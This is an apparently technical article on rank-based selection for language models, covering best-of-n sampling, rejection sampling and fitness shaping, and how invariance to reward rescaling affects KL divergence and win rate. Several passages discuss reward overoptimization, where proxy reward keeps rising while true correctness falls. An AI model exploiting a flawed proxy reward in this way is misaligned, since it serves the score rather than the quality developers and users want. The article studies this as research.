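# Rank-based selection and fitness shaping: what invariance to reward rescaling secures, and why flawed rewards are still overoptimized

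## What it means for a selection rule to use only the order of scores

Rank-based selection means choosing among candidates by the order of their scores, ignoring how large the scores are. Developers of language models use it to pick one of several answers a model has written. Researchers in evolutionary computation, a fairly separate field, use it to decide which trial solutions should guide the next round of a search.

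The candidates come from a base model. For a language model, this is the model as it stands, which can write a different answer each time it runs on the same prompt. A reward model, usually a second neural network trained on human judgements, takes the prompt and each answer and returns a single number as the score. A selection rule then uses the scores to choose an answer. The best-known rule, best-of-n, draws n answers independently from the base model and returns the one with the highest score.

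The proxy reward is the number the reward model outputs. The true reward is the quality the developers want that number to measure, such as whether a program passes its tests or how useful a well-informed reader would find an answer. Developers use a proxy because, in most applications, nobody can observe the true reward at the moment of selection.

### Order, rank and quantile

A strictly increasing transformation is a function h with h(a) > h(b) whenever a > b. Examples include doubling every score, adding 7, exponentiating and, if the scores are positive, taking logarithms. Squaring can change the order when some scores are negative, since −3 and 2 become 9 and 4. Suppose a reward model gives four answers the scores −1.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.1. Exponentiation turns these into 0.22, 1.35, 1.49 and 8.17. The last answer now has a much bigger lead, but the answers still rank 1 to 4 from lowest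 to highest, as they did before.

An answer's score quantile u is the share of the base model's outputs for the same prompt that score lower, so an answer at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of them. Unlike a rank, u does not depend on which other candidates were drawn, and a strictly increasing transformation of all the scores does not change it. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) uses quantiles because raw scores have no common unit. In its data, the typical standard deviation of scores within a prompt was between 0.63 and 0.97 for two reward models, and between 0.005 and 0.01 for a third. A gap of 0.02 is therefore negligible for the first two models but at least two standard deviations for the third.

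Two more quantities measure how far selection has moved the outputs and what it has gained. The KL divergence of a selected distribution π from the base model π₀ is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions coincide. The win rate is the probability that a judge prefers an output of π to an output of π₀. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) counts a tie as half a win, so the base model's win rate against itself is exactly 0.5.

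A rule that discards the lower-scoring half of the base model's outputs makes every remaining output twice as likely, so the KL divergence from the base model is log 2, about 0.69 nats. The remaining outputs have an average score quantile of 0.75, which is also their win rate against the base model under the proxy reward. Neither the KL divergence nor this win rate depends on the scale of the scores. Under the true reward, the win rate can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, depending on how well the proxy's order matches the true one.

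### Which operations depend on the sizes of the scores

| What the rule computes from the scores | Changes of scale that leave the result the same |
|---|---|
| Which candidate is highest, which are the top k, the ranks, the score quantiles | Every strictly increasing transformation |
| z-scores; which of two averages is larger | A shift and a positive rescaling |
| Exponential weights with a fixed temperature | A shift only |

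Each item in the first row depends only on the order of the scores. The second row includes standardisation, a very common method that subtracts the batch mean from each score and divides by the batch's standard deviation. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (Ackermann and Peluchetti, 2026) discusses it alongside rank-based shaping, which replaces each score by its rank divided by the number of candidates, minus one half. Both methods control the size of an update, but rank-based shaping is more robust to nonlinear rescaling. For example, the scores 1, 2 and 3 have z-scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Exponentiating the scores changes the z-scores to −1.00, −0.36 and 1.37, but leaves the rank-based values at −0.17, 0.17 and 0.5.

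Exponential weights are even more sensitive to rescaling. Each candidate gets a weight of exp(βr), where r is its score and β a fixed constant, divided by the sum of these values over all candidates. Adding 7 to every score has no effect because the change cancels in the division, but doubling every score squares the ratio between any two weights. One fix is to set β to one over the standard deviation of the current scores, which makes the weights invariant to positive rescaling too. Ackermann and Peluchetti needed this fix on simulated robot-control tasks, where one of their optimisers produced no useful controllers with a fixed β.

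The same exponential appears in the standard way of training a language model against a reward model, which maximises the average proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base model. The ideal solution multiplies each output's base probability by exp(r/γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two very good answers. Annotators would prefer the first to some reference answer 99% of the time, and the second 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and γ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by about 10. If the scores are first passed through a strictly increasing function, the logarithm of a logistic function centred on the reference answer, the factor drops to 1.01. A rule that picks the higher-scoring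 answer picks the second in both cases.

When a score is a sum of parts, rescaling the total does not change which answer best-of-n selects, but rescaling the parts before adding them can. In another example from Wang and colleagues, one answer beats its reference with probability 0.9 on each of two properties, say helpfulness and harmlessness, while a second answer does so with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. The raw scores of each answer add up to 4.39. Transforming each part before adding puts the first answer ahead, with 1.8 times the weight of the second.

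Comparing policies by their mean scores uses more than the order of the scores. Suppose one policy returns an output with score 1 or an output with score 9, each half the time, and another always returns an output with score 4. The first policy has the higher mean, 5 against 4. If we replace every score with its natural logarithm, the order of the outputs stays the same, but the first policy's mean becomes (0 + 2.197)/2 = 1.099 and the second's becomes 1.386, so the second is now higher. Which policy has the higher mean depends on how much better a 9 is than a 4 and how much worse a 1 is, and the order doesn't determine those differences. The win rate of one policy against the other is 0.5 on either scale, because it depends only on which output scores higher.

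### What comparisons can establish about a reward

Using only the order of scores matters because their sizes may not be trustworthy. Whether they are depends on how the reward model was trained. Most reward models are trained on comparisons in which an annotator picks the better of two answers.

Imagine first that annotators never err. Then a true reward r and any strictly increasing transformation h(r) lead to the same choice on every pair, and no amount of data could tell them apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general account of how far different kinds of data pin down a reward, and error-free comparisons come out as a source of ordinal information only. (They study sequences of actions whose rewards add up, and there the sums can constrain the individual rewards somewhat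 further.)

Annotators' comparisons reveal more about the scores when the annotators sometimes make mistakes. The usual Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the gap between their scores. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference and a gap of 2 to 88%, so the size of the gap can be calculated from how often annotators disagree. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if the model is true, the data determine the scores up to an added constant. Wang and colleagues add that this constant may differ from prompt to prompt.

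*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces the logistic curve to an assumption that the difference between annotators' private biases towards two answers follows a logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian instead, the result is Thurstone's model. The choice affects how far apart the scores are. If annotators prefer answer A to a reference 90% of the time and answer B to the same reference 99.9% of the time, B's lead over the reference is 3.1 times A's under the logistic model and 2.4 times A's under the Gaussian one. Those two percentages can't determine which model is right, but B ranks above A under both.

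A wrong link between score gaps and preference probabilities does not show up during training. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the fit then approaches the Bradley-Terry model closest, in KL divergence, to the actual preference probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs were compared. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports experiments in which the true link was linear but most of the competing algorithms assumed a logistic one. The average return of one competitor fell by at least 200 in both test environments, compared with 50 for the proposed method, which uses a sign estimator and does not need to know the link. These experiments tested training rather than selection, so they are only indirect evidence about best-of-n.

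Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. This is correct for choosing among sampled answers but too strong for optimising language models in general, because training with a KL penalty also depends on the sizes of the scores, as the factor of 10 above illustrates.

If the sizes of the scores are doubtful, so is their average. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) therefore judges policies by win rate instead of expected reward. Sriraman and Block object similarly to measuring a reward model by its squared error, because multiplying all its scores by ten changes the squared error but not the answers that best-of-n returns. They instead use the pairwise error, which is the share of random pairs of base-model outputs that the proxy puts in the wrong order. A pair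 counts as half an error if either the proxy or the true reward, but not both, scores its two outputs equally.

They also doubt whether a numerical true reward exists, beyond an order, when people can learn about it only through comparisons. That doubt seems fair for conversation or creative writing. It is much weaker when the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, since the average is then the share of correct answers. Preference data on choices between gambles would also determine the sizes of rewards, up to a shift and a positive rescaling. Someone who takes the sure 4 over an even chance of 1 or 9 reveals something about the gaps between rewards that error-free comparisons of single outputs could not.

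### Two conditions for the invariance

The first condition is that all the candidates in a comparison go through the same transformation. Best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change which answer it selects. But if the answers to a thousand prompts are pooled and the top tenth kept, those constants affect which prompts supply most of the selected answers. A length penalty breaks the condition even within a prompt, because two answers with equal scores but different lengths get different adjusted scores, so the adjusted score is no longer a function of the original one.

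The second condition is that the transformation neither creates ties nor breaks them. Capping scores at 5 never reverses a pair, but it ties every candidate above 5, and the rule must then choose among them by some other means, typically at random. Rounding does the same on a smaller scale. Jacobson and colleagues stored their scores in bfloat16, a compact 16-bit number format, and found that only 6% to 40% of the scores in a pool of 960 answers were distinct, depending on the models and data. These ties had little effect, lowering the average quantile of the selected answer by about 0.001 at most for n of 80 or more. Ties can do more harm in other cases. The logistic function is strictly increasing in exact arithmetic, but in bfloat16 it turns scores of 7 and 12 alike into exactly 1, which erases the order among the top candidates that best-of-n has to choose between.

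When both conditions hold, we don't need to know the reward model's units or whether its training assumed the right link function. But the reward model can still be wrong about some answers. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes how, as n grows large, the proxy reward of the selected answer can keep rising while its correctness peaks and then falls. This is called overoptimization, and increasing n can cause it without any retraining. A rule that ignores the sizes of scores treats a very high score the same as a narrow first place, but a bad answer that ranks first still ranks first under any order-preserving rescaling.

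## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so we can write down the distribution of its answers without knowing which reward model will score them.

### The distribution of the selected answer

Suppose first that scores are continuous, so that no two answers tie. The score quantile of a random base-model answer is then uniform between 0 and 1. The answer that best-of-n returns has a quantile below u only if all n candidates do, which happens with probability uⁿ because the draws are independent. Differentiating gives the density of the selected answer's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. The base model's density is 1 at every quantile, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹.

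With n = 4, the highest-scoring answer becomes four times as likely as before, the median answer half as likely, and an answer at the 10th percentile (u = 0.1) only 1/250 as likely.

An answer at quantile u beats a random base-model answer with probability u, so the win rate of best-of-n against the base model is n/(n + 1), the average of u under the new density. Counting gives the same result. If best-of-n gets n of n + 1 random answers and the base model gets the other, each answer is equally likely to be the highest, so the base model wins one time in n + 1.

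The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the multiplier, log n + (n − 1)·log u, over the selected answers. For a uniform u, −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The selected answer has the highest of n quantiles, so its −log u is the smallest of n such exponential variables, which has mean 1/n. The average of log u is therefore −1/n, and the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

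| n | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Quantile above which answers become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 0.630 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 0.936 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 0.993 |

Best-of-4 does slightly better than discarding the lower half of the outputs, which has a win rate of 0.75 at 0.69 nats. Gains then shrink as n grows. Going from 64 draws to 1,000 takes about 16 times as much computation and adds 1.4 percentage points of win rate. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), by Hilton and Gao, estimates that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws per answer. In OpenAI's summarisation work, reinforcement learning had typically reached 10 nats before the true reward began to fall. Small values of n can still compete with training. In WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 outperformed the model trained with reinforcement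 learning, though perhaps partly because it could visit many more websites.

### Discrete outputs

Hilton and Gao gave the KL formula for distributions in which no single output has positive probability, but it became common to quote the formula without this condition. Text does not meet the condition, because it is discrete and a short answer such as "Paris" can have a large probability by itself. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that for discrete outputs the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. The exact probability that best-of-n returns an output y is F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the share of base-model outputs that score no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the share that score strictly lower.

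The simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one unless all n draws miss it, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 3.17 at n = 64 and keeps growing. The win rate levels off at 0.75 because half of the comparisons end in ties, which count as half a win. In general, once best-of-n returns the top output nearly every time, more draws barely change the distribution.

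The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n candidates. If no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For answers that each have a probability below one in a billion, this bound is about 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. The win rate n/(n + 1) is also an upper bound, and its error is at most (n − 1)δ/2. Most long answers should be improbable enough for both formulas to be accurate, but short factual ones are not. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, for the capital of France, the formula was already far off at n of about 20. Their proposed estimate, which uses the base model's probability of the selected answer, stays close to the true value in their numerical examples.

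These bounds assume that no two outputs share a score, which can be false even when every output is very improbable. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, and a fifth of the base model's programs are correct. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it never moves more than log 5, or 1.61 nats, from the base model, however large n is.

The KL formula overestimates how far best-of-n moves from the reference model. Papers that plotted win rate against the formula therefore made best-of-n's trade-off between win rate and KL divergence look worse than it was.

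### What the invariance secures

Where the continuous formulas apply, n alone determines both the win rate under the proxy reward and the KL divergence. Before the reward model is trained, a developer who wants a win rate of 0.95 can set n = 19 and expect a KL divergence of 2.0 nats.

The result of training with a KL penalty can't be forecast this way, because it depends on the units of the scores. Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The ideal solution, with weights exp(r/γ), then has a KL divergence of s²/(2γ²). With γ = 0.5 and s = 0.8, which is typical of two of the reward models that Jacobson and colleagues measured, this comes to 1.28 nats. With s = 0.008, which is typical of their third model, it comes to 0.00013 nats, so the same training would change almost nothing unless γ were lowered. In practice, developers try several values.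 In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) ran their reinforcement-learning baseline with four penalty strengths between 0.001 and 1, and the reward it reached depended heavily on the choice.

Best-of-n also limits the influence of any one score, since it cannot multiply an answer's probability by more than n. If the base model writes a certain kind of answer once in a million times, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, however high the reward model scores it. Exponential weights have no such limit. With γ = 1, a lead of 10 points multiplies the odds by 22,000, so rare high scores can dominate the calculation. This makes it hard to estimate the normalising constant, the sum that turns the weights into probabilities. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples with scores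 from a standard normal distribution and γ = 0.1.

The limit of n is loose when n is large, however, so it does not prevent overoptimization.

### The scale hidden in the base model

Best-of-n sets its own reward scale. The multiplier n·uⁿ⁻¹ equals n·exp((n − 1)·log u), which has the form of the ideal solution for training with a KL penalty, with log u in place of the reward and γ = 1/(n − 1). Sessa and colleagues derived this equivalence, with a small correction for discrete outputs, and Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) reached a closely related result in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. Choosing n therefore sets the penalty strength, which is 1/3 for n = 4 and 1/63 for n = 64.

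The logarithm shrinks differences near the top of the scale. Moving from the median to u = 0.9 raises log u by 0.59, moving from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it by 0.095, and moving from 0.99 to 0.999 raises it by only 0.009. With n = 64, an answer at u = 0.99 gets about 400 times the weight of one at 0.9, but an answer at 0.999 gets only 1.8 times the weight of one at 0.99. Best-of-n therefore does much more to avoid bad answers than to distinguish among excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this shape, together with the invariance, makes the log-quantile reward harder to exploit than an ordinary one. Their training curves don't settle this, because they show the proxy reward and the KL divergence, and neither would reveal a wrong order among the top answers.

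Since u is a position within the base model's outputs, changing the base model changes the weights even if the reward model stays the same. For example, a reward model might score two answers at 1 and 2, and its scores for the outputs of three base models might follow normal distributions.

| Base model's scores | Quantiles of the two answers | Multipliers at n = 4 | Second multiplier divided by first |
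|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.84 and 0.98 | 2.38 and 3.73 | 1.6 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 and 0.84 | 0.50 and 2.38 | 4.8 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 0.69 and 0.84 | 1.32 and 2.38 | 1.8 |

Exponential weights with γ = 1 would favour the second answer by a factor of 2.7 in all three rows, whereas under best-of-4 the factor varies threefold. Best-of-4 also more than doubles the first answer's probability with the first base model but halves it with the second, which might be the same model after some fine-tuning. Two developers who both report "best-of-4 with the same reward model" may therefore be favouring quite different answers.

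The scale of the rewards also differs from prompt to prompt. If scores are continuous, best-of-64 shifts the answer distribution for every prompt by a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the base model, whether the candidates differ enormously or hardly at all. When all the answers are about equally good and noise decides their order, best-of-n still selects just as strongly, while exponential weights on the raw scores would leave the base model nearly unchanged. This is a real drawback of ignoring the size of reward differences, and Gui and colleagues accept that a small win and a large win should count differently when rewards have an absolute scale.

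Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, encounter the same trade-off while studying a different goal, which is for at least one of k attempts at a problem to succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the ideal policy departs most readily from the base model on prompts where success is rare, and less readily on prompts the model already solves reliably. The ideal policy is harder to compute for continuous rewards, so they replace the reward with its base-model quantile to get an explicit formula. This formula applies the same function of the quantile to every prompt, so it no longer distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones.

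### How close best-of-n comes to the best trade-off

A selection rule could use many increasing functions of u besides its logarithm. Gui and colleagues worked out which function gives the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. The win rate is the average of u, so the problem is to maximise the average of u minus a penalty on the KL divergence. The standard solution, with u in place of the reward, gives optimal weights of exp(cu), where a larger c allows a larger KL divergence.

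Integrating over u from 0 to 1 gives a normalising constant of (eᶜ − 1)/c and a win rate of 1/(1 − e⁻ᶜ) − 1/c. The KL divergence is c times this win rate, minus the logarithm of the normalising constant. An early version of the preprint gave the normalising constant as the win rate, which can't be right because the constant exceeds 1 for every positive c. At c = 2, the constant is 3.19 and the true win rate is 0.66. The revised version has a correct expression in the main text but repeats the old one in the appendix.

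Best-of-n is never far from this optimum. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-2 wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy with the same KL divergence wins 67.6%. At n = 4 they win 80.0% and 80.4%, and at n = 64 they differ by about 0.0002 percentage points. The two policies are nearly the same because log u is close to u − 1 when u is near 1, where most selected answers lie when n is large. They differ more on low-ranked answers. Best-of-4 reduces the probability of the worst answer to zero, while the optimal policy keeps about 4% of it and multiplies the probability of the best answer by 4.95 instead of 4.

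*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n that draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. This small change closes most of the remaining gap between best-of-n and the optimal policy. Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of the optimal policy with the same expected reward.

All of this concerns win rate as measured by the proxy reward. Calculating how much true reward a policy gives up is a separate problem that requires assumptions about the proxy's errors.

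### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n is inefficient because it generates n answers for every one it returns. Several groups have therefore trained models to sample from the best-of-n distribution in a single draw.

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, draws n answers to each training prompt and keeps the best and the worst. One part of the training raises the probability of the best answer. The other trains the model until its log odds of the best answer against the worst exceed the base model's by (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)). This is the average increase under best-of-n itself, and it equals 18.15 for n = 8. The target depends only on n, so there is no penalty strength to tune, although developers still have to choose how to balance the two parts. BoNBoN keeps best-of-n's full invariance to rescaling, because rescaling the scores, even differently for each prompt,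 leaves its training data unchanged.

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts. They compared it with DPO and IPO, which train directly on preference pairs. BoNBoN reached high win rates with little change in answer length, while DPO and IPO nearly doubled the length at comparable win rates. Both parts of BoNBoN's training mattered. Training only to raise the probability of the best answers helped only marginally, and training only on the comparison of best with worst tended to favour very long answers. Because the reward model that ranked the training answers also determined the wins, the experiment measures how well BoNBoN imitates best-of-n and could not have detected overoptimization.

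Variational best-of-N, from Amini and colleagues, uses the log-quantile formula instead. Its objective is, to a close approximation, n − 1 times the average of log u, minus the KL divergence from the base model. They optimise this with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Here n is a coefficient, so raising it requires no extra samples. The method estimates u, an answer's quantile, by comparing the answer's score with the scores of a few hundred base-model answers to the same prompt. A statistical test found no significant difference between score distributions estimated from 250 and 600 answers for any of 5,000 prompts. But the test compares whole distributions, and for large n the top of the distribution matters most. An answer that beats all 250 gets an estimated quantile of 1, whether its true quantile is 0.999 or 0.99999.

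The objective is fully invariant, but one implementation is only partly so. For their summarisation experiment, Amini and colleagues smoothed the estimates of log u by fitting an exponential curve to them. The fitted curve depends on the spacing of the raw scores, so only shifting the scores or multiplying them by a positive constant is guaranteed to leave training unchanged.

In the first experiment with variational best-of-N, a small model was trained to write positive film reviews. Of the training runs that no other run beat on both KL divergence and performance, half came from variational best-of-N. The ranking of the other methods depended on how performance was measured. DPO supplied 42% of the best runs and ordinary PPO 4% by win rate, but 10% and 33% by average reward. In the summarisation experiment, with n = 100 and a separate, larger reward model as judge, variational best-of-N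 clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly matched its win rates at high ones. Best-of-n itself outperformed all the trained imitations in both experiments.

BoNBoN performed much worse here than in its own paper. It accounted for only 4% to 7% of the best film-review runs, and its summaries got much worse at high temperatures. Each paper reported better results for its own method, and the two papers used different models and tasks, so I would not draw strong conclusions from how the methods rank.

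The 2025 method of Matrenok and colleagues trains on u instead of log u, so it aims at the optimal exp(cu) policy rather than at best-of-n. The normalising constant, which would have taken 10⁴⁰ samples to estimate from raw scores, is known exactly, and the model can learn from single scored answers instead of pairs. On LeetCode programming problems, the average share of tests passed by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. The method did better than DPO even though it discards the units of the pass rate, which are meaningful.

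*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of imitation can make a model at most as good as best-of-n sampling from its base model. J-BOND, the practical version of Sessa and colleagues' method, avoids this limit by replacing the fixed base model with an "anchor", a slowly updated average of the model being trained. It compares each new answer with two answers from the anchor. An answer that scores below both gets a reward of −log 16, and any other answer gets 0. For an answer at the anchor's median, the expected reward is log 0.5, exactly the log of its quantile. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved more proxy reward for a given KL divergence than the reinforcement-learning baseline at any of its four penalty strengths, and Google used it to train several of its open Gemma models.

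J-BOND is still invariant to reward rescaling, since it only uses which answers score higher, but it no longer fixes the KL divergence from the original model. As the anchor improves, answers that once earned 0 start to be penalized, so the model has to keep changing to avoid the penalty. In the Gemma experiments, the KL divergence rose steadily throughout training, so its final value depends on when the developers stop.

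## Rejection sampling and repeated rounds of selection

Developers often fine-tune a model on selected answers, usually its own, and call the procedure rejection sampling. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the name to computational statistics, where it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding some draws so that the rest follow a harder one. Papers on language models use the term more loosely. Many use a rank-based method, which keeps the best answers to each prompt. The other methods are not rank-based. Many papers keep every answer above a fixed score, and a few use the statistical method itself.

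### Keeping the best answers to each prompt

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) samples n answers to each prompt in a batch, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answer to each, and repeats with the updated model until the proxy reward stops rising. Like BoNBoN, RAFT is fully invariant to rescaling. On a dialogue dataset, RAFT with n = 32 raised the average proxy reward of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO.

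Dong and colleagues also tested RAFT and PPO with noisy scores. In one test they picked a fifth of the prompts at random, shifted all the scores for each of those prompts by a common amount, and added independent noise to each answer's score. PPO then learned much more slowly and ended with a lower noise-free reward, while RAFT trained about as well as before. The common shift cannot affect RAFT because it preserves the order of each prompt's answers. The independent noise can change that order, but the selected answers were still much better than the model's average.

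RAFT has an optional KL penalty that breaks the invariance. It subtracts a multiple of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from each score before ranking, where π is the current model. Suppose the multiple is 0.1, and two answers have scores of 2 and 1.5 and log ratios of 8 and 1. The adjusted scores are 1.2 and 1.4, so the second answer ranks higher. If we double the original scores, the adjusted scores become 3.2 and 2.9, and the first answer ranks higher.

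*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes the same best-per-prompt rule. Meta sampled only from its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on the selected answers. Early versions used this method alone, and later ones added PPO.

In newer training reports, the first filter is often correctness. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which describes a model that answers questions about weather data, keeps only attempts that get full credit from an automatic verifier. From these, it selects at most two per question, preferring fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. Rescaling any of these criteria leaves the selection unchanged. If the developers had added the three into one score, the selection would have depended on how many words count as much as one error.

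### Keeping everything above a threshold

*Marathoner* (2026) uses "rejection sampling" for a different rule, which keeps every attempt that passes all of the task's unit tests. A teacher model produced 40,820 such attempts, and the developers fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) draws four answers to each question and keeps those whose reward reaches a threshold chosen for the type of task.

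The answers that a fixed threshold accepts depend on the scale and offset of the scores. With a threshold of 1, the scores 0.5, 1.2 and 3 give two accepted answers. Adding 1 to every score gives three, and halving every score gives one. The selection stays the same only if the threshold goes through the same transformation as the scores. A threshold set at a quantile of the scores does this automatically, and so does one set at the score of a reference answer. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) uses a reference, rejecting any piece of reasoning that fails to improve on a prediction made from the user's history alone. Unit tests also avoid the problem, because whether an answer passes every test doesn't depend on how scores are scaled.

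Normalising the scores first helps only partly because, like standardisation, it doesn't protect against nonlinear rescaling. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a method called ReST by rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 and keeping answers above 0.7. Scores of 0, 6, 8 and 10 become 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so two answers pass. If the scores are squared before they are normalised, they become 0, 0.36, 0.64 and 1, and only one passes.

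Some developers combine the two rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives code that takes the best of 16 answers to each prompt and keeps it only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. Adding a constant to all the scores can therefore change which prompts remain in the training set, even though the same answer still scores highest for each prompt.

Unlike best-of-n, a threshold selects more strongly on some prompts than on others. If a share p of a model's answers pass, sampling only from those answers gives a distribution with a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the original, or 4.6 nats when one in a hundred passes. In *Zephyrus-R1*, 31.7% of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts earned full credit with the required tool, against 55.0% for a 27-billion-parameter model. Keeping only those attempts would therefore shift the small model's distribution by 1.15 nats and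 the large model's by 0.60.

### Ranking a pool of answers to many prompts

A developer can also pool the answers to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring answers overall. Lambert compares this with keeping the best answer to each prompt, using five prompts with four answers each. The last column shows what happens if we add 0.35 to every score for prompt 5.

| Prompt | Scores | Best per prompt | Top five overall | Top five after the shift (original scores) |
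|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | none |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none | 0.6 and 0.5 |

Before the shift, pooling selects no answers to prompt 5. After it, two of the five selected answers are to prompt 5 and none are to prompt 1, although the order of answers within each prompt, and therefore the best answer to each, is unchanged.

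Pooled selection is still invariant when the same transformation applies to every prompt's scores. But when a reward model is trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change how well the model fits the data. Dong and colleagues therefore call comparing such scores across prompts meaningless, and mainly use the per-prompt rule. They note that pooling needs fewer samples, since one answer per prompt is enough, and that it works when scores are comparable across prompts, as they are when each score is the share of tests passed. Replacing each score with its quantile within its own prompt would restore the invariance but discard any real information about which prompts have better answers.

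### Accepting answers at random

Statistical rejection sampling aims to draw answers from the ideal solution for training with a KL penalty, where an answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r/β) and π₀(y) is its probability under the base model. Liu and colleagues draw an answer from the base model and accept it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest available score. Because r_max is the same for every answer, the accepted answers follow the ideal distribution.

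Suppose three equally common answers score 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. Their acceptance probabilities are 0.135, 0.368 and 1, so the top answer makes up 67% of the accepted sample. Doubling the scores changes the probabilities to 0.018, 0.135 and 1 and raises the top answer's share to 87%. Best-of-n selection from these three candidates returns the top answer in both cases.

As β approaches 0, the sampler accepts only the highest-scoring answer still available, so keeping the top k of n answers is a limiting case. Liu and colleagues argue that this limit relies too heavily on the reward model, and that β should be larger when the reward model is less reliable. But choosing β sensibly requires scores with meaningful sizes. They use a model that estimates how often one answer beats another, and convert its estimates to scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. A different link function would turn the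 same preferences into different acceptance probabilities.

Their full method, RSO, samples 64 answers, accepts 8 with β = 0.5, uses the reward model to label pairs of them, and trains on those pairs. On Reddit summaries, β = 0.5 gave a higher win rate than 0, 0.05 or 5, but the proxy reward was the judge, so this result doesn't show that a larger β reduces overoptimization. Human raters preferred RSO's summaries 48% of the time, against 21% for DPO and 10% for a variant that skipped the acceptance step. When a separate, larger reward model compared summaries with the references, RSO won 82% of the time and RAFT 69%. But RSO learns from pairs and RAFT from single answers, so the selection rule may explain little of that gap.

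### How repeated rounds add up

Suppose fine-tuning reproduces the best-of-n distribution perfectly, and the developer then applies best-of-n to the new model with the same reward model. We can measure each answer by its score quantile in the original base model. After one round, an answer falls below quantile u with probability uⁿ. In the second round, the selected answer falls below u only if all n candidates do, which has probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u to the power n². Each further round raises the probability to the nth power, so k rounds produce exactly the distribution of best-of-nᵏ from the base model. Sessa and colleagues based the repeated version of their imitation method on this fact.

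| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent single round | KL divergence from the original model (nats) | Median answer's position in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-8 | 1.20 | top 1 in 12 |
| 2 | best-of-64 | 3.17 | top 1 in 93 |
| 3 | best-of-512 | 5.24 | top 1 in 739 |
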